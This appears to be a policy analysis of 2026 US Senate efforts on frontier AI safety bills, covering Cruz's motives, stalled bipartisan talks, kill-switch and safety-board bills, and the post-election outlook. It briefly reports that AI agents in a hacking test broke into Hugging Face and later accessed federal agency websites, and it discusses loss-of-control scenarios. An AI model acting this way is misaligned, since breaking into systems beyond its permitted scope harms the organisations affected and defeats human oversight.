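Cruz's motives matter most of any gatekeeper's. His conduct would support the claim that the AI safety movement's toxic reputation leads gatekeepers to hold up bills if he had cited the movement as a reason, or had treated similar bills better when they had no connection with it.

There is no known statement of the first kind about S. 2938. Cruz objected to the NO FAKES Act on free speech grounds and said the GUARD Act needed more work. He may have said something different to colleagues in private, and a chair can ignore a bill without explaining why.

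Cruz's treatment of other bills is mixed evidence. He voted for the GUARD Act, and he also scheduled the four children's bills of August if they came from his committee. None of these bills had much to do with the safety movement, but they differ from S. 2938 because they concern children. The NO FAKES Act is a somewhat better comparison. It had a Republican sponsor and support from both parties, and its cause was unrelated to effective altruism, but Cruz still blocked it.

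Cruz had blocked another AI safety bill by the same method the day before. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that the bill's sponsor, Mark Warner of Virginia, promised to keep trying. In the same week, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that separate negotiations had stalled. Cruz was evidently willing to stop several kinds of AI bills, including one from a member of his own party. A general preference for fewer rules and a wish to control what Congress passes on AI would explain this at least as well as a dislike of the safety movement.

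The fact that S. 2938 stalled therefore adds very little to the case for the gatekeeper version. A better test may come after 3 January 2027, when the bill lapses unless Congress has enacted it. Democrats take over the Senate that month, so Cruz will lose his chair. If Hawley and Blumenthal reintroduce the bill and a Democratic chair also leaves it off the agenda, Cruz's opinion of the movement will look even less important.

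## What happened to Senate talks on frontier AI after the incidents of 2026?

Talks among Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar stalled at the end of September without producing a bill. Their draft went further than S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, because it would have let the government stop the release of a model it judged unsafe. None of the three will hold the same position in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and Klobuchar becomes governor of Minnesota.

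### What changed between June and September

In early June 2026, Congress looked unlikely to pass an AI law that year. Trump had just signed his order on voluntary testing, and Sam Altman was touring Capitol Hill to promote OpenAI's plan for federal rules, which included mandatory review of models. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, replied "It's June" when asked whether Congress could pass something in 2026. Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the legislation. Hawley and other populist Republicans did not want to give AI companies anything that looked like a victory.

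In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. METR investigated the attack and found that about 700 agents had taken part. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* says that this and later incidents strengthened lawmakers' existing concerns about AI. The Senate talks were already in trouble when OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies.

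In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to coordinate on how fast it develops AI. Altman agreed, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. AI-related stocks fell worldwide on the next trading day, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

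The September warnings from Coxon and Amodei made frontier AI a more urgent subject in the Senate. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat, said in AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. But at least some senators were working on the subject before the warnings. Cruz had scheduled a committee markup before the August recess, then cancelled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

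### What the senators were negotiating

The senators had published no text by mid-September, so the known details come from their public remarks and from aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters anonymously. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters' first report. The draft would have applied only to the most capable models, such as those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

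Developers would have had a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could have asked a company to prove it was meeting this duty and could have sent government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean.

The definition matters a great deal. American courts sometimes judge a precaution by comparing its cost with the size of the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose a model could help somebody cause $1 trillion of damage. If the chance of this is one in 10,000, the expected loss is

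$1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million,

and a company should take any precaution that costs less than that and removes the danger. If the chance is one in a million, the figure drops to $1 million. Nobody can yet estimate such chances well, so a company and a federal auditor could easily disagree a hundredfold about what the law required.

The draft would also have let the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. If officials could block a model first and leave the company to sue, a mistaken decision might keep a safe product off the market for months. But a dangerous model might be on sale before a judge ruled if officials needed court approval to block it. Dean Ball's description of S. 2938 as a "federally mandated veto point"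 would fit this draft much better.

In return, the draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. AI companies wanted relief from differing state rules, and earlier Republican attempts to override them had lost momentum. Pre-emption tied to a federal duty of care was easier to defend than those attempts, which would have removed state rules without replacing them. But safety advocates still faced the risk that a weak federal duty could displace stronger state laws.

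The draft may have covered fewer dangers than S. 2938. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If his description was complete, the draft left out loss of control, the danger most closely associated with the "doomer" label, although the summer's incidents were examples of it. Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks posed by AI models".

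### Why the talks stopped

A deal seemed close for a few days. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By the next day they were again at odds over how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Thune told reporters that Congress could guard against the "more consequential threats" without harming America's position in the AI race. The statements are compatible, but a senator worried mainly about the race would probably want lighter testing than Klobuchar did.

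On 29 September Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated, but "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

None of the reported reasons concerned effective altruism or "doomers". The senators disagreed about how much power to give the government, as they might over any new regulator. By September 2026 Cruz was openly negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk that gave the government more power over companies than S. 2938 did, which makes it less likely that he left S. 2938 off his committee's agenda because the subject embarrassed him. He may have preferred a bill that he controlled and that overrode state laws.

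### Two senators tried to go around the talks

On 16 September, without waiting for the negotiators, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to install a kill switch, but the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. That morning, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Kennedy as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably during the lame-duck session too. He thought his own was the only practical idea in the near term.

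Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that he feared an open-ended requirement would affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. A threshold like the one in S. 2938 would deal with most of that problem. Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy said another study could cause further delay.

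Their exchange is evidence about the movement's reputation because neither man had to talk about superintelligence. Kennedy warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could in the worst case produce a model beyond effective human control. Safety researchers have made this argument for years, and one of them, Stuart Russell, recommended a kill switch to Hawley and Blumenthal in 2023. Kennedy may have got the idea of a kill switch elsewhere, since emergency stop buttons are common on dangerous machines. But he evidently did not think that sounding like a "doomer" would hurt his bill, and Paul reportedly objected on practical grounds.

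Cruz blocked the other attempt on 29 September, when Warner sought unanimous consent for a Democratic bill to create an AI Safety Board with access to new models 45 days before their release. Trump's voluntary scheme asks companies for up to 30 days. Cruz also had a reason to object as a committee chairman, since unanimous consent would have settled the subject without his committee while he was still negotiating it. He does not seem to have been objecting to Warner himself, because Belmore reports that the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax authority.

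### Trump called it a hoax and a conspiracy

Even if the senators had agreed on a bill, Trump would probably have vetoed it. On 14 September he said that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters took this to mean that he would not sign a bill with new rules.

That month Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", and AP reports that he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". The second remark is more relevant to the toxicity claim, because in it he also attacked the people who want the limits. It is some of the better evidence for the gatekeeper version, particularly since his allies were attacking effective altruism at the same time. But he may have adopted the accusation because it suited his existing policy of fewer AI rules.

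On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and stressed self-regulation. Amodei was among the 31 guests, although officials had earlier advised against him meeting the president. House Speaker Mike Johnson also attended. The day before, Johnson had told Fox Business that the country did not need a moratorium and would lose the race with China if it "hyper-regulated" AI. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation. A Senate bill would therefore have faced resistance in the House before it reached Trump.

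### The election changed who controls the agenda

In November, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

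That figure is weak evidence of fear of catastrophe, because the question combined AI with data centres. Someone angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as someone afraid of superintelligence. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres.

Congress did little on frontier safety in the weeks after the election. There is no known record that the markup Cruz had mentioned, or a floor vote on any frontier safety bill, took place by early December. However, the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill on energy permits that included protections for households against the costs of data centres. Congressional leaders also worked on adding chip export limits to the defence bill. Lack of time therefore cannot fully explain the inaction on frontier safety, though the energy and chip measures already had much broader agreement.

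House members took a smaller step by launching an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that plans to help write bills and respond to AI incidents. Its co-chairs are two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran. More than two dozen members had joined by the end of November. The caucus cannot pass legislation, but at least one Republican was willing to help lead a group with "AI safety" in its name.

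### Democrats disagree about a select committee

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wanted the next majority leader to create a select committee on AI, a temporary panel to combine work now divided among many committees. He withheld his endorsement in the leadership contest and wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, about making AI safety a priority. He also wanted strong requirements for outside evaluation of models.

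Van Hollen supported a joint congressional committee. He had also made limits on AI and data centres part of his platform, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*. Schumer won the leadership vote on 1 December and had not said where he stood on a new committee, but his spokeswoman promised an "ambitious AI agenda" for January.

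Existing committee leaders have a reason to resist the plan because they could lose jurisdiction over AI. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, said he wanted to see the details, and Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse the plan. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions.

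A select committee might have helped S. 2938, which stalled in a committee where neither of its original sponsors sat. But many select committees can only investigate and recommend. That kind of committee would give the subject more attention but leave decisions on bills to the existing chairs.

In an AP story carried by WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Cruz also said that senators of both parties were already discussing the subject for the coming year. He hoped they would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". He was about to lose his chair and could easily have said nothing, which suggests that he did not think the subject disreputable.

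### What has to start again in January 2027

Besides the 2025 bills, supporters of these frontier AI proposals will have to start again unless Congress enacts them by 3 January:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Main provision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Duty of care and power to block models | No introduction known |
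| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Kill switch under company control | Paul blocked it |
| AI Safety Board bill | Warner (D) | Access to models 45 days before release | Cruz blocked it |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban on releasing superintelligence, with a pause on advanced AI | No vote known |

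The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from June 2026, comes closest to the Senate draft. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if that activity posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, now wants it to override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, and to add audits for recursive self-improvement. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced it, has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

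The talks will also need new Senate negotiators. Thune will no longer control the timetable, and Cruz will lose his chairmanship. Klobuchar takes office as governor in January and has indicated that she will appoint her own Senate successor, according to CBS News' *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint U.S. Senate successor*.

Even if all 56 Democrats support a bill, they will need Republican votes:

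- to end debate in the Senate: 60 − 56 = 4 Republicans
- to override a veto in the Senate: 67 − 56 = 11 Republicans
- to override a veto in the House: 290 − 259 = 31 Republicans, or slightly fewer if Democrats win the undecided seats.

Hawley, Kennedy, Cruz and Thune could plausibly provide four Republican votes for a bill, though overriding a veto would be far harder. All four have supported some kind of federal action on AI's dangers, but Hawley emphasises liability, Kennedy wants a kill switch and Cruz wants to override state laws.

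Neither reconciliation nor a weaker filibuster would solve this. *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader* (Shutt and Figueroa) reports that Schumer said Democrats would use reconciliation if Republicans refused to cooperate, and would soon debate changes to the filibuster. Reconciliation needs only a simple majority but is limited to taxes and spending, so it could fund government testing but not impose a duty of care. Weakening the filibuster would remove the need for four Republican votes, but Trump could still veto the bill. He said in November that he expected to veto many bills and then demand changes in return for his signature. An AI bill might pass through such a bargain, most likely with strong pre-emption, which he and the companies want.

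### Did senators change their minds about the movement?

By the autumn of 2026, the Republican senators Cruz, Thune and Kennedy were each publicly discussing severe risks from AI. Two of the most powerful Republicans in the Senate were negotiating over one of the AI safety movement's main concerns in the same weeks that the movement's standing with Trump's circle was falling. This counts against the policy version of the toxicity claim.

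Senators did not necessarily think better of the movement. A senator who despised effective altruism would still have had reason to act after hundreds of AI agents attacked a company. He could also cite the heads of AI companies, who had less to gain from frightening people than a campaign group did. These executives still had some self-interest in giving warnings, because federal rules can burden smaller rivals and override state laws, and Altman was already asking for such rules in June. But a senator who quotes Altman is unlikely to be accused of repeating the views of billionaire donors.

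The incidents and industry warnings were also partly connected to the movement. METR, which publicly explained what the agents had done at Hugging Face, is part of it. Anthropic, which Amodei runs and where Coxon worked, has long had ties to effective altruism. If senators listened to these people because they worked with the technology, and would have ignored the same message from an advocacy group, that fits the credit version of the toxicity claim.

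Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047, won a House seat in November even though critics had tied him directly to effective altruism, an association that one critic had called "toxic." His San Francisco district is so strongly Democratic that his victory is weak evidence about Republicans. He is proposing federal safety standards with independent verification, fines for companies that violate them and protection for whistleblowers.
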